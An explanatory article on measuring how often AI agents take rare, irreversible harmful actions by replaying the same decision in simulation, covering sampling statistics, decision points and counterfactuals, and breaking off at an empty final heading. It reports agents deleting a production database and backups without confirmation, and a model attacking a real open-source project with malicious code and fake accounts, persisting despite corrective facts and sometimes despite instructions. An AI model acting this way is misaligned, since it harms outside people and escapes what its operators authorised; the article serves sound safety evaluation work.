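# Judging an AI's rare irreversible actions by simulating the same decision many times

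## The question and the terms it needs

Repeated simulation estimates how likely an AI agent is to take a harmful, irreversible action. An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, send messages or delete files. Evaluators put the same model in the same situation many times, with simulated tools in place of real ones, and count how often it takes the harmful action. The method matters most for actions an agent may take once or never, because records of its real use contain almost no examples of them.

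On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, the agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the product for testing, when it used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at the hosting provider Railway. This also deleted the backups. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports, from the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane, that the deletion took nine seconds, with no request for confirmation, and that the outage lasted more than thirty hours. Railway later helped to recover the data, but such recovery is not always possible. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming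 Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes another case, in October, in which an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show.

If the same agent had faced the same problem with the same token a day later, it might have stopped and asked. Nobody would have written about it, but the agent would have been just as dangerous as when it deleted everything.

The deletion is weak evidence about the agent. If one agent would delete the database in half of such situations and another in one of a hundred, a deletion is fifty times more probable from the first. Seeing one should shift opinion towards the first agent, but rates of 20%, 50% and 90% all remain plausible. An uneventful run is much weaker evidence. An agent with a rate of one in a hundred leaves the database alone 99% of the time, and an agent with a rate of one in a million almost always does,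 so one such run barely helps distinguish them, even though their rates differ by a factor of ten thousand. The evidence also has a selection effect, because the PocketOS case is known because the deletion happened, and nobody has counted the runs in which an agent held a similar token and left the data alone.

Anyone who has access to a language model and the text it was given can rerun its decision as often as the budget allows. This is impossible with a human engineer, because nobody can return the engineer to the moment before the command with no memory of what followed. Rerunning the decision is a way to examine the model's policy, which is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which it chooses its next output or action from what it has seen so far. Changing the weights or sampling settings creates a different policy, while changing the instructions puts the same policy into a different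 situation.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue for this shift of attention in the study of models' written reasoning, because a model defines a distribution over many possible chains of thought and a single sample is an inadequate guide to it. In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of agent safety tests, which they think confuse the run an agent happened to produce with the runs it could produce.

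A model's actual frequencies can be far from the intended ones, so it isn't safe to assume that the policy follows the instructions, even though that would take less work than sampling. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model, cast as a security patrol, had to pick one of four servers to inspect, over 1,024 independent calls. An attacker who strikes one server succeeds 75% of the time against a patrol that picks each server with equal probability. An attacker who had learned the models' biases would have succeeded 96.6% of the time in one case and 99.9% in another.

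### Rollouts, judges and the failure rate

A rollout is one complete run of a model from a given starting point. The model produces output, a tool responds, the model uses that response to produce more output, and so on until the model stops or reaches the evaluator's limit. Many papers call this a "trajectory".

A judge is the program, model or person that decides whether a rollout contains the harmful action. Its verdict is yes or no, which one can write as 1 or 0. The failure rate is the probability of a 1, under a stated starting point or a stated distribution of starting points. In symbols, with $\tau$ for a rollout, $J(\tau)$ for the verdict and $P(\tau)$ for the probability that this rollout occurs,

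$$p = \mathbb{E}[J(\tau)] = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,J(\tau).$$

The sum adds up the probabilities of all possible harmful rollouts. Because each verdict is either 0 or 1, the expected verdict equals the probability of harm. For example, if three rollouts in a thousand are harmful, the average verdict is 0.003. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) define the quantity they estimate this way in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. One of their examples of a harmful event is a combination of tool calls that deletes important data.

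The definition relies heavily on the judge to decide what counts as a failure. If an agent issues a delete command and a permission error stops it, someone measuring data loss will not count a failure, but someone measuring what the model is disposed to do probably will, and the two will report different rates from identical rollouts. Lin and colleagues, for instance, count a rollout as safe when its tool call is malformed, because such a call never reaches the outside world.

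Judges also make mistakes, and a judge that is a language model may give different verdicts on the same rollout. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images and tools, ran its judge three times on the same recorded runs. The measured success rates of two models varied with standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. Repeating the whole run, including the agent, gave 1.21 and 0.70 points, so the judge's variation was about as large as the agent's. This hardly matters for a success rate near 40%, but when failures are rare, the judge's errors can far outnumber them. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless rollout in a thousand, the measured rate is about a thousand times too high.

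### Three sources of chance

Chance enters a rollout in three places, and a failure rate means little until one knows which of them it averages over.

The first kind of chance is which situation arises. Most coding tasks never bring an agent holding a powerful token near a production database. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* deals with this kind of chance. It imagines an engineering assistant $M$ that receives a project description $x$ and suggests an action $M(x)$, which a "catastrophe detector" $C$ then judges. The target is the probability of $C(M(x))$ when $x$ comes from a distribution $D$. In this notation each description leads to one action, so the estimate averages only over situations.

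The outcome also depends on what the model samples once it is in the situation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a procedure called the decoder draws one and adds it to the text on which the next step depends. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace how a small difference at one step can lead to a different tool call and then to a different course of events. They also point out that the output is the same every time if the random-number generator's state, the weights, the text, the decoder and the numerical details of the computation are all fixed. Evaluators who want to estimate how often a model makes a given decision therefore let the generator's state vary.

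This second source can change the outcome of a task on its own. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, one model attempted the same task several times, with the software reset to an identical state before each attempt. Its scores ranged from zero to 67.9% of the available points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times, so the same agent would both succeed and fail on more than a third of the problems. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

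Bjarnason and colleagues also tried temperature zero, the setting at which the decoder should always take the most probable token. One agent's score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten passes through the problems. They attributed this to rounding, how servers batch requests, and the environment. So an operator cannot turn a probabilistic policy into a fixed one by changing a setting, at least on ordinary serving systems.

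The last source is how the environment responds. A hosting provider may carry out a delete command at once or ask for confirmation, a request may time out, and a colleague may answer a message or be away. Yang and colleagues hold the input fixed and average over the model's possible continuations, which leaves this source out. Lin and colleagues include tools but treat each response as fully determined by the model's call, so their score also averages only over the model's sampling. Their score ignores rollouts below a chosen likelihood threshold, so it differs slightly from a failure rate as defined above. Bjarnason and colleagues ran real tools, so their figures mix variation from the model's sampling with variation from the environment.

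Where a rollout starts determines what counts as the situation and what counts as the world's response. At PocketOS, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and deleted the volume to "fix" it. The mismatch is part of the world's response if rollouts begin with the original task, since it may or may not occur, but it is part of the situation if they begin just before the deletion. One would expect a much higher deletion rate from the later start, even though the model is the same.

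Two agents with the same overall rate can also be quite different. Let both fail in 1% of rollouts. Agent A has a 1% chance of failing in every situation. Agent B fails with certainty in one situation out of a hundred and never in the others. Write $p(x)$ for the failure rate in situation $x$. The variance of a single verdict then splits exactly in two:

$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[p(x)(1-p(x))\big] + \operatorname{Var}_x\big[p(x)\big].$$

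The first term is chance within situations, and the second is difference between them. All of agent A's variance is in the first term, and all of agent B's is in the second. This decomposition is the law of total variance, which *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) applies to the related problem of separating noise in the scoring of one artifact from real differences between artifacts. Both agents fail about once in a hundred rollouts, so one rollout in each of many situations cannot distinguish them, but repeated rollouts within a situation can. Over a hundred rollouts in one randomly chosen situation, A has a 63% chance of failing at least once, while B has a 1% chance of failing every time and otherwise never fails.

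### Many runs and single decisions

Small failure rates matter because agents run so often. If each run fails with probability $p$, it passes with probability $1-p$. If the runs are independent, all $n$ of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

while the expected number of failures is simply $np$. For a failure rate of one in a million:

| Independent runs | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
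|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

In the row for a million runs, the expected number of failures is one, but there is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. A thousand runs, as in the earlier row, would be a respectable test before release but would almost surely find no failures.

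Crane wrote that "systemic failures" in the way companies connect agents to their infrastructure had made the PocketOS deletion "not only possible but inevitable". One incident cannot show that the deletion was inevitable for that agent on that afternoon, but the claim may well be right about the industry, because a tiny $p$ and a very large $n$ make it close to certain that a deletion will happen somewhere. Yang and colleagues add that with perhaps a billion people running agents continuously, even a failure rate of one in a billion can produce many failures.

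All of this assumes independence. Copies of one model that face the same situation share any flaw the model has, as with agent B, so they can fail together.

For a decision taken once, $n$ is 1 and the formula gives $p$. No one can observe an expected count of 0.000001 failures in a single run, so the risk has to be judged from $p$ and how bad the failure would be. The two cases also call for different precision in estimating $p$. If an operator of ten million runs underestimates $p$ by a factor of ten, they will see a hundred failures instead of the expected ten and discover the error. Someone who authorises a single action on the same estimate takes ten times the risk they expected and will very probably never find out.

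The Alignment Research Center defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Even across a large fleet, one expected occurrence of such behaviour is far too many. To hold the chance of at least one failure in a million independent runs to 1%, the failure rate must be about one in a hundred million. Rates that low are very hard to measure by plain repetition, so Yang and colleagues sample from an altered model and reweight the results.

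### Before the action and after it

People estimate failure rates for two purposes. One is to forecast an action that the agent has not yet taken. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this purpose in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where they warn that a model may give safe responses throughout a small trial and then reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. A forecaster does not know which situations will arise, so they must also estimate the distribution of situations. That is often the least certain part of the estimate, and if the mix of tasks is wrong, the forecast will be poor even if the failure rate for that mix was measured perfectly.

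The other purpose is to interpret an action that the agent has already taken. The situation is on record, and the open question is whether the model's policy usually produces that action there or does so only rarely. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the decision in simulation to find out whether the attack was typical, and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). The test itself had already provided a rough figure. The model took unsanctioned actions of some kind in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

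An investigator starts from a situation chosen because something went wrong in it. If the model deletes the database in 90 of 100 reruns from that point, the deletion was not a fluke and is likely to happen again in the same situation. But the 90% applies only to that situation. A forecaster also needs to know how often the model reaches that situation in ordinary use.

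## Running the same decision again

To rerun a decision, an evaluator has to return the model to the decision point, which is the moment in a run where the repetitions start, together with everything the model has seen by then. The evaluator also has to simulate the consequences of the model's new actions so that they don't affect the real world. Each new rollout from the decision point is called a replay.

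### Building a replay

Rerunning a decision starts with the record of the original run. For the PocketOS deletion, the record would have to contain the instructions, every command the agent sent, every response it received, the model version, the sampling settings and the list of tools. It should also include the model's reasoning, since that may have led to the deletion.

The evaluator then chooses a decision point and gives the model back what it had seen by then. This is easy for a short run, since a language model carries nothing from one step to the next except the text. Long runs produce more text than a model can take in, so agents on long tasks use compaction, in which the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. Mythos 5's attack on a software project went through nine such cycles, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9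 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). A replay can also start from a summary. In their investigation for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Järviniemi and colleagues used the original test's compaction process to write summaries just before key events. But if the original run had no compaction at that moment, the replay starts from a summary the model never worked from, which may leave out details that influenced the model.

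The rerun also needs a substitute for the tools. The simplest substitute plays back the recorded responses, but it fails as soon as the model issues a new command. If the environment is software, such as a database, the evaluator can restore a copy that responds correctly to any command. A human software maintainer can't be copied, so AISI had a language model write the responses. It used a version of Petri, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes as a tool that simulates whole scenarios with language models. The simulator had no internet access and took its details from the recorded transcripts.

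The randomness that used to come from the environment now comes from the simulator. The replays therefore measure how often the target model, the one under investigation, fails in an environment that another model generates step by step. A simulator that lets every command succeed will probably give a different failure rate from one that returns realistic errors.

The evaluator samples continuations from the decision point with new random draws, usually up to a fixed number of turns. This limit is part of the rate's definition, since an agent that would attack on turn 60 counts as harmless under a limit of 50.

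Finally, the judge labels each rollout, and the share labeled harmful is the estimate. In the AISI replays the judge was Claude Opus 5, which sorted each rollout into one of five categories. Järviniemi and colleagues merged these categories into a yes or no, and counted preparing an attack as a yes.

### Where the replay starts

Suppose that every harmful run passes through some state $s$ on its way to the harm. Then the failure rate from the beginning is a product:

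$$p = P(\text{reach } s)\times P(\text{harm}\mid s).$$

A replay from $s$ estimates only the second factor. The first factor can be so small that the overall rate is far lower than the rate in replays.

A hypothetical agent's ordinary task is to tidy up a company's cloud storage. In one out of 100 runs, a credential fails. In one out of 60 of those runs, the agent looks for another credential and finds a token with broad permissions. In one out of 100 of those, it concludes that the production volume is a disposable copy. When it does, it deletes the volume 60% of the time. The agent never deletes the volume in any other way.

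| Decision point | Chance of getting here from the row above | Failure rate from here |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | | 0.0001% |
| The credential has failed | 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| The agent has found the token | 1 in 60 | 0.6% |
| The agent has concluded that the volume is a copy | 1 in 100 | 60% |

Before the agent starts an ordinary task, the risk is one in a million, so using the 60% from a report on late replays would overstate it by a factor of 600,000. Once the agent has been seen to conclude that the volume is a copy, using the one in a million would understate the risk by the same factor.

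A hundred late replays give a fair estimate of the 60%, while a hundred complete runs would almost certainly contain no deletion. But the evaluator still has to estimate how often the agent reaches the last row, perhaps from logs of ordinary use, and if that estimate is ten times too high, the overall rate will be too. If the agent can also reach a deletion by other routes, the product of the two rates covers only part of the risk.

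Replays from a whole series of decision points can show where a run went wrong. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened after $t$ steps, and let $p_t$ be the failure rate from there. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}\mid h_t] = p_t.$$

The rate stays the same on average from one step to the next, so if it rises in some continuations, it falls in others. After the agent has found the token, for example, one continuation in 100 leads to a rate of 60% and the other 99 lead to zero, which averages to 0.6%. In a run that ended in harm, the rate must have climbed to 100% by the end. If replays show that it jumped from 0.6% to 60% at one sentence of the model's reasoning, an investigator would look for the cause there. If it jumped when a tool responded, they would look at the tool first.

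### New draws or the same draws

Many fresh replays, each with new random draws, show how often the model does something. They don't show how one particular run would have changed under different conditions, such as whether the agent would still have deleted the volume if someone had told it that the data was live. That requires a strict counterfactual, in which one fact changes and the random draws stay the same. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) stresses this distinction, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. Changing the input and sampling again is an intervention, which ranks below a counterfactual in that hierarchy.

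To keep the draws the same, one needs to know how a random draw turns into a token. The model's probabilities don't settle this, since they only fix how often each token comes up. The Gumbel-max construction supplies a rule. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, take the logarithm $\ell_v$ of its probability and add a random number $U_v$. The token with the highest total is the next one:

$$T=\arg\max_v\,(\ell_v+U_v),\qquad U_v=-\ln(-\ln R_v),$$

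where each $R_v$ is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. This formula for $U_v$ gives what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and with it each token comes up exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. For a strict counterfactual, one keeps all the $U_v$, changes the fact in the text, lets the model compute new probabilities and again takes the token with the highest total. This continues token by token.

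Usually nobody has saved the $U_v$, but the observed text narrows them down, because they must have given the observed token the highest total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* includes an algorithm that samples values consistent with the text, so one can produce counterfactual versions of existing text.

Suppose an agent chooses between two tokens, "delete" and "ask". It deletes with probability 50%, or 20% if the text mentions that the data is live. With only two tokens, the Gumbel-max rule is equivalent to drawing a single number $u$, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent deletes if $u$ is below the probability of deletion. In the recorded run it deleted, so $u$ was below 0.5. If the text had mentioned that the data was live, the agent would still have deleted only if $u$ was below 0.2. Given that $u$ was below 0.5, the probability of this is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. A fresh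 replay with the same mention draws a new $u$, so the agent deletes with probability 20%.

Both figures are right. The fall from 50% to 20% is the relevant one for deciding whether to add the warning to future runs, and the 40% is relevant to whether the missing warning was to blame for this deletion. The 40% implies a 60% chance that the warning would have prevented it.

The 40% depends on an assumption that no number of replays can test. If the draws for the changed text are independent of the original draws, the agent still deletes in 50% of runs without the extra fact and 20% with it, but the counterfactual probability is 20%. If instead the agent with the extra fact deletes when $u$ is above 0.8, the two frequencies are again 50% and 20%, but none of the original runs that ended in deletion would have done so with the fact. The counterfactual is a modelling choice unless the decoder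 uses the Gumbel-max rule and someone saved the random values, in which case the program determines it.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) defends the choice by appealing to counterfactual stability. If the model picked token A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, and a change in the text raises A to 0.7, the model should still pick A. The Gumbel-max rule guarantees this, which seems reasonable to ask of a counterfactual. But *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) stresses that such counterfactuals always make the observed token more probable, as in the example, where the figure is 40% instead of 20%. Over a long text, this can preserve wording more than meaning. Once the new text has diverged from the old, the random values for the 200th token apply to a different sentence, and it's unclear why they should still matter. An agent's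 tools add a further difficulty, because a strict counterfactual would also have to hold the environment's randomness fixed.

### Replaying an attack with the facts changed

The two investigations of Mythos 5 compared frequencies over many fresh replays. In the original tests, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, where each had to find a protected piece of data, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one.

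Mythos 5's rate of 21% (nine of 43 runs) averages over two networks and includes runs with faulty instructions that put part of the intended route off limits. It therefore isn't the failure rate of any single decision. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with those instructions, which is a separate count from the nine. The nine runs also contained different kinds of action, from guessing passwords to the attack that AISI considered the most serious.

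In that attack, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. In its reasoning, the model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. So perhaps it attacked because it thought they weren't real, and would have stopped if it had known they were.

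Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by changing the facts. They summarised the run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, after it had already made one hostile approach to the maintainer. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, so even their baseline differed slightly from the original decision. Then they made up to 16 edits that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real outsider. One edit made the account older than the exercise, and another added that nothing in the test network used the project. They could also add that the maintainers were not among the authorised targets and that an attack would have consequences for real people. Other edits removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as evidence of a simulation.

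They ran 25 replays with no edits, 25 with two, 25 with four and so on up to 16, which made 225 in all, each with a limit of 50 turns. For the intermediate numbers they picked the edits at random. The attack frequency did not fall as the edits accumulated, and with all 16 in place Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of the 25 replays. (The true rate could still be a little below 100%, since 25 runs are not many.)

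Starting from the same summaries, the investigators also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. With about four edits, it was already more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The edits affected its answers, but it still attacked in situations it described correctly when asked, so a simple mistake about the facts is a poor explanation of the attack.

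Järviniemi and colleagues also kept the 16 edits and added a section that told the model in capital letters not to attack the maintainers, and told it to reverse what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 replays. That is a lot for a forbidden action, even though the summary contradicted itself by still including the submission of the code in a ranked list of next steps. The researchers point out that an operator would often put such a restriction in the instructions instead of a summary, and it might have been more effective there.

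### Early and late in the same run

Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident at the same time as AISI. It also replayed the attack without real internet access, but started from several points in the run. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. That fell to 13% when the investigators edited its earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. When replays started from the middle of the attack or later, it stopped on its own in 2% of them, and in 5% when the investigators edited the transcript to show that the developers were real.

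An early edit lowered the attack rate by 70 percentage points, while a late one made almost no difference. AISI's replays began after the first hostile approach to the maintainer, so their results fit Anthropic's late figures well. But Anthropic's early edit put a worry about harm into the model's own reasoning, whereas AISI put facts into a summary. A model may be more likely to act on a concern that appears to be its own. Separating the effect of timing from that of wording would require inserting the same sentence at every decision point.

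Anthropic hypothesizes that an attack gathers a kind of "momentum". An AISI result also suggests this. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 replays with all 16 edits. The further the attack had gone, the more often the model answered that the maintainer was simulated. They had Opus 5 assess whether the tool responses could justify this answer. It found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, and evidence for a link in only one. The record of the model's own attack had grown over those turns, so it is a more likely source of the change than anything the model had learned about the maintainer.

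Anthropic also put newer models into the same situation, and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. AISI did the same with a larger group of models, and across ten of them, 42% of replays continued the attack. In both cases, the other models were continuing work that Mythos 5 had done. Working by themselves, they might have reached such a situation more often or never, depending on how cautious they were. These comparisons therefore cover only the second factor of the product, the chance of harm once the situation has arisen. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic lists this as a limitation, along with simulated tool responses and judges whose verdicts it could not fully check by hand.

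### What an edit adds to a rate

Two agents might each delete a production volume in 80% of replays. Adding one sentence to the text, stating that the data is live, might cut the first agent's rate to 2% but leave the second's at 80%. The original rate doesn't show this difference, which matters for what to do next. Better storage labels would make the first agent fairly safe but wouldn't help with the second.

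Editing one fact at a time measures this directly. If $h$ is the text at the decision point and $h_i$ the same text with fact $i$ added, the effect of the fact is

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{harm}\mid h_i)-P(\text{harm}\mid h).$$

The difference is causal for this agent in this situation, because the evaluator changed nothing else. It can still mislead when the effect of one fact depends on another. Two clues may stop an agent together but not separately, so adding either one alone shows no effect. If either clue would be enough by itself, removing one from a text that contains both also changes nothing.

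AISI's design handles this better because it added facts in randomly chosen sets. One can compare the replays that included a given fact with those that did not, which averages the fact's effect over many combinations of the others, but each comparison needs many replays.

An effect is also hard to see when the rate is close to 100%. Suppose that Mythos 5 would continue the attack in 99.9% of replays without a certain fact, and that adding the fact multiplies the odds of stopping by ten. The attack rate would still be about 99%, and there would be a 78% chance that the model never stopped in 25 replays. AISI's flat results therefore rule out a large effect of the 16 edits on the attack rate, but some of the facts may still have raised the odds of stopping without visibly changing that rate. With the instruction not to attack, the model did stop in 22 of 25 replays, so it was not simply ignoring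 the edited summary.

### From one situation to a hundred

To find out whether such attacks also happen in other situations, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. In each one, the model started with a cybersecurity challenge, a specified target, and a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. The judge recorded how far the model went towards attacking an outsider, from looking into a third party to attempting to deliver malicious code. The researchers ran each scenario two to five times per model to measure how often each behavior occurred.

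| Model | Rollouts | Attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Mythos 5's behaviour in the incident was clearly not peculiar to one project or one faulty instruction. But the 60% applies only to situations where legitimate approaches have already failed, because every scenario starts there, and a model that solves its challenge at the first attempt never reaches that point. The figure is also an average over scenarios, so it doesn't show whether the attacks are spread evenly, as with agent A, or concentrated in some scenarios, as with agent B.

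Some of the lower rates are less reassuring than they look. In 153 of its 200 rollouts, Opus 4.8 reached its limit on text before its limit on turns, and it might have attacked more often if it could have continued. The newer Anthropic models showed more signs of suspecting a test, which could partly explain their lower rates.

The two models with a rate of zero also differ. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack on an outsider, and when it held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed one, and mainly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for going no further. With fewer obstacles, its rate would probably rise above zero before Opus 5.5's.

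## What a count of failures can show

In AISI's hundred simulated scenarios, Mythos 5.1 attempted to deliver malicious code in one of 300 rollouts and Opus 5.5 in none. If AISI ran everything again, the order of those two models could easily reverse, because counting failures works badly when they are rare. It works well for common failures, such as Mythos 5's 60%, which would probably change by only a few points.

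### The estimate and its error

Direct sampling means running the unaltered target model $n$ times from the stated starting point and counting the failures. With $k$ failures, the estimate of the failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{k}{n}.$$

If the runs are independent and each fails with probability $p$, then $k$ has a binomial distribution, and the estimate typically misses the true rate by about one standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For rare failures it is more useful to divide the standard error by $p$, which gives the relative error:

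$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

The expected number of failures in $n$ runs is $np$, where $p$ is the failure rate. When $p$ is small, the relative error of the estimated rate is about one divided by the square root of that number, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. Getting that many takes about a million runs at a rate of one in ten thousand, and a hundred million at one in a million. At a rate of 60%, which is too high for this approximation, 67 runs are enough for the same relative error.

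*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language model tests, recommends a 95% confidence interval that extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. This method assumes a large number of test questions and is unreliable when failures are few. Mythos 5 continued its attack in three of the 25 replays in which it was told not to, which gives an interval from −0.7% to 24.7%. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, as if the evaluator knew the rate exactly.

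Exact intervals avoid both problems by using the binomial probabilities directly. For three failures in 25, the upper end is the failure rate at which the chance of three or fewer failures is 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which the chance of three or more is 2.5%. Over many experiments, intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

| Result | Estimate | Exact 95% interval |
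|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 25 | 12% | 2.5% to 31.2% |
| 9 failures in 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| 0 failures in 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.0% (upper bound only) |
| 25 failures in 25 | 100% | 88.7% to 100% (lower bound only) |

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs during AISI's original test. With only 43 runs, the highest plausible rate in the interval is more than three times the lowest. The interval is also calculated as if the runs were independent draws from one mix of situations, although they took place on only two simulated networks. The uncertainty for networks in general is larger, and two networks are too few to estimate how much larger.

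### When nothing fails

A clean record is compatible with any rate that would often produce one. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which $(1-p)^n$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs, falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred clean runs give an upper bound of about 3%, and a thousand give about 0.3%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

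The bound means that an agent with a failure rate above 3% would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3%. Calculating the probability that the rate is below 3% requires an additional assumption, discussed at the end of this section.

The rule also works in reverse. When Mythos 5 attacked in 25 of 25 replays, the chance of its not attacking was at most about 3/25, or 12%. (The exact figure is 11.3%, which gives the 88.7% in the table.)

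After an incident, the original run doesn't belong in the count with the replays. Investigators chose that decision point because the run had failed, so it would count as a failure whatever the failure rate was. If 100 replays produce no failures, the count is zero in 100, not one in 101. The original failure does show that the rate is above zero, at least if the replays reproduce the situation faithfully. Together with 100 replays without a failure, it suggests that the agent did something it rarely does in that situation.

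### Ten thousand replays of one scenario

Replaying one scenario ten thousand times gives a precise failure rate for that scenario. But because every replay tests the same scenario, together they count as only one sample for predicting how the agent will behave across its ordinary work.

Suppose that an evaluator draws $m$ scenarios at random and runs $K$ replays of each. With $p(x)$ for the failure rate in scenario $x$, the variance of the overall estimate is

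$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\operatorname{Var}_x[p(x)] + \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(x)(1-p(x))\big]}{K}\right).$$

More replays per scenario shrink only the second term, which comes from chance within scenarios. The first term comes from differences between scenarios, and only more scenarios can reduce it. Miller works this out for test questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Having the model answer every question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and six answers cut it by five ninths, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

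Agents A and B from the first section show how large the effect can be. Both fail in 1% of rollouts, but A fails equally often in every scenario, while B fails only in one scenario out of a hundred. If an evaluator runs 10,000 rollouts, 100 for each of 100 scenarios, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points for A and 1 percentage point for B, which is as large as its failure rate.

There is also a 37% chance that B fails in none of the 100 scenarios. The evaluator then sees 10,000 rollouts without a failure, applies the rule of three to all of them and reports an upper bound of 0.03%, although the true rate is 33 times higher.

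When results within a group tend to resemble each other, statisticians use clustered standard errors, which account for the degree of resemblance. If the results within a group always agree, each group counts as a single observation. Miller computed clustered standard errors for several standard language model tests. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test.

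This correction doesn't work when there are no failures, because the clustered standard error is then zero. The safe course in that case is to apply the rule of three to the number of scenarios instead of the number of rollouts. The resulting bound holds however strongly replays of the same scenario resemble each other, as long as the scenarios are independent.

AISI ran Opus 5.5 three times in each of 100 scenarios. The upper bound is 1% if all 300 rollouts are independent, and 3% if rollouts of the same scenario may resemble each other to any degree. GPT-5.5 had five clean rollouts per scenario, which lowers the first bound to 0.6% but leaves the second at 3%. This uncertainty matters little when the rate is high. Mythos 5's 60% rate has a standard error of 2.2 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on how much the five rollouts of each scenario resemble each other, so the attacks were common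 either way.

All these figures assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations of interest. Järviniemi and colleagues had an automated pipeline write theirs, so the bounds strictly apply only to scenarios it would write. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even an innocent rewording of a request can change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude.

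With a fixed budget, running one rollout in each of many scenarios gives the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate, but it can't distinguish agent A from agent B. Two or three rollouts per scenario are a reasonable compromise when new scenarios are easy to write, and more make sense when writing them takes a lot of work.

### When the judge errs more often than the agent

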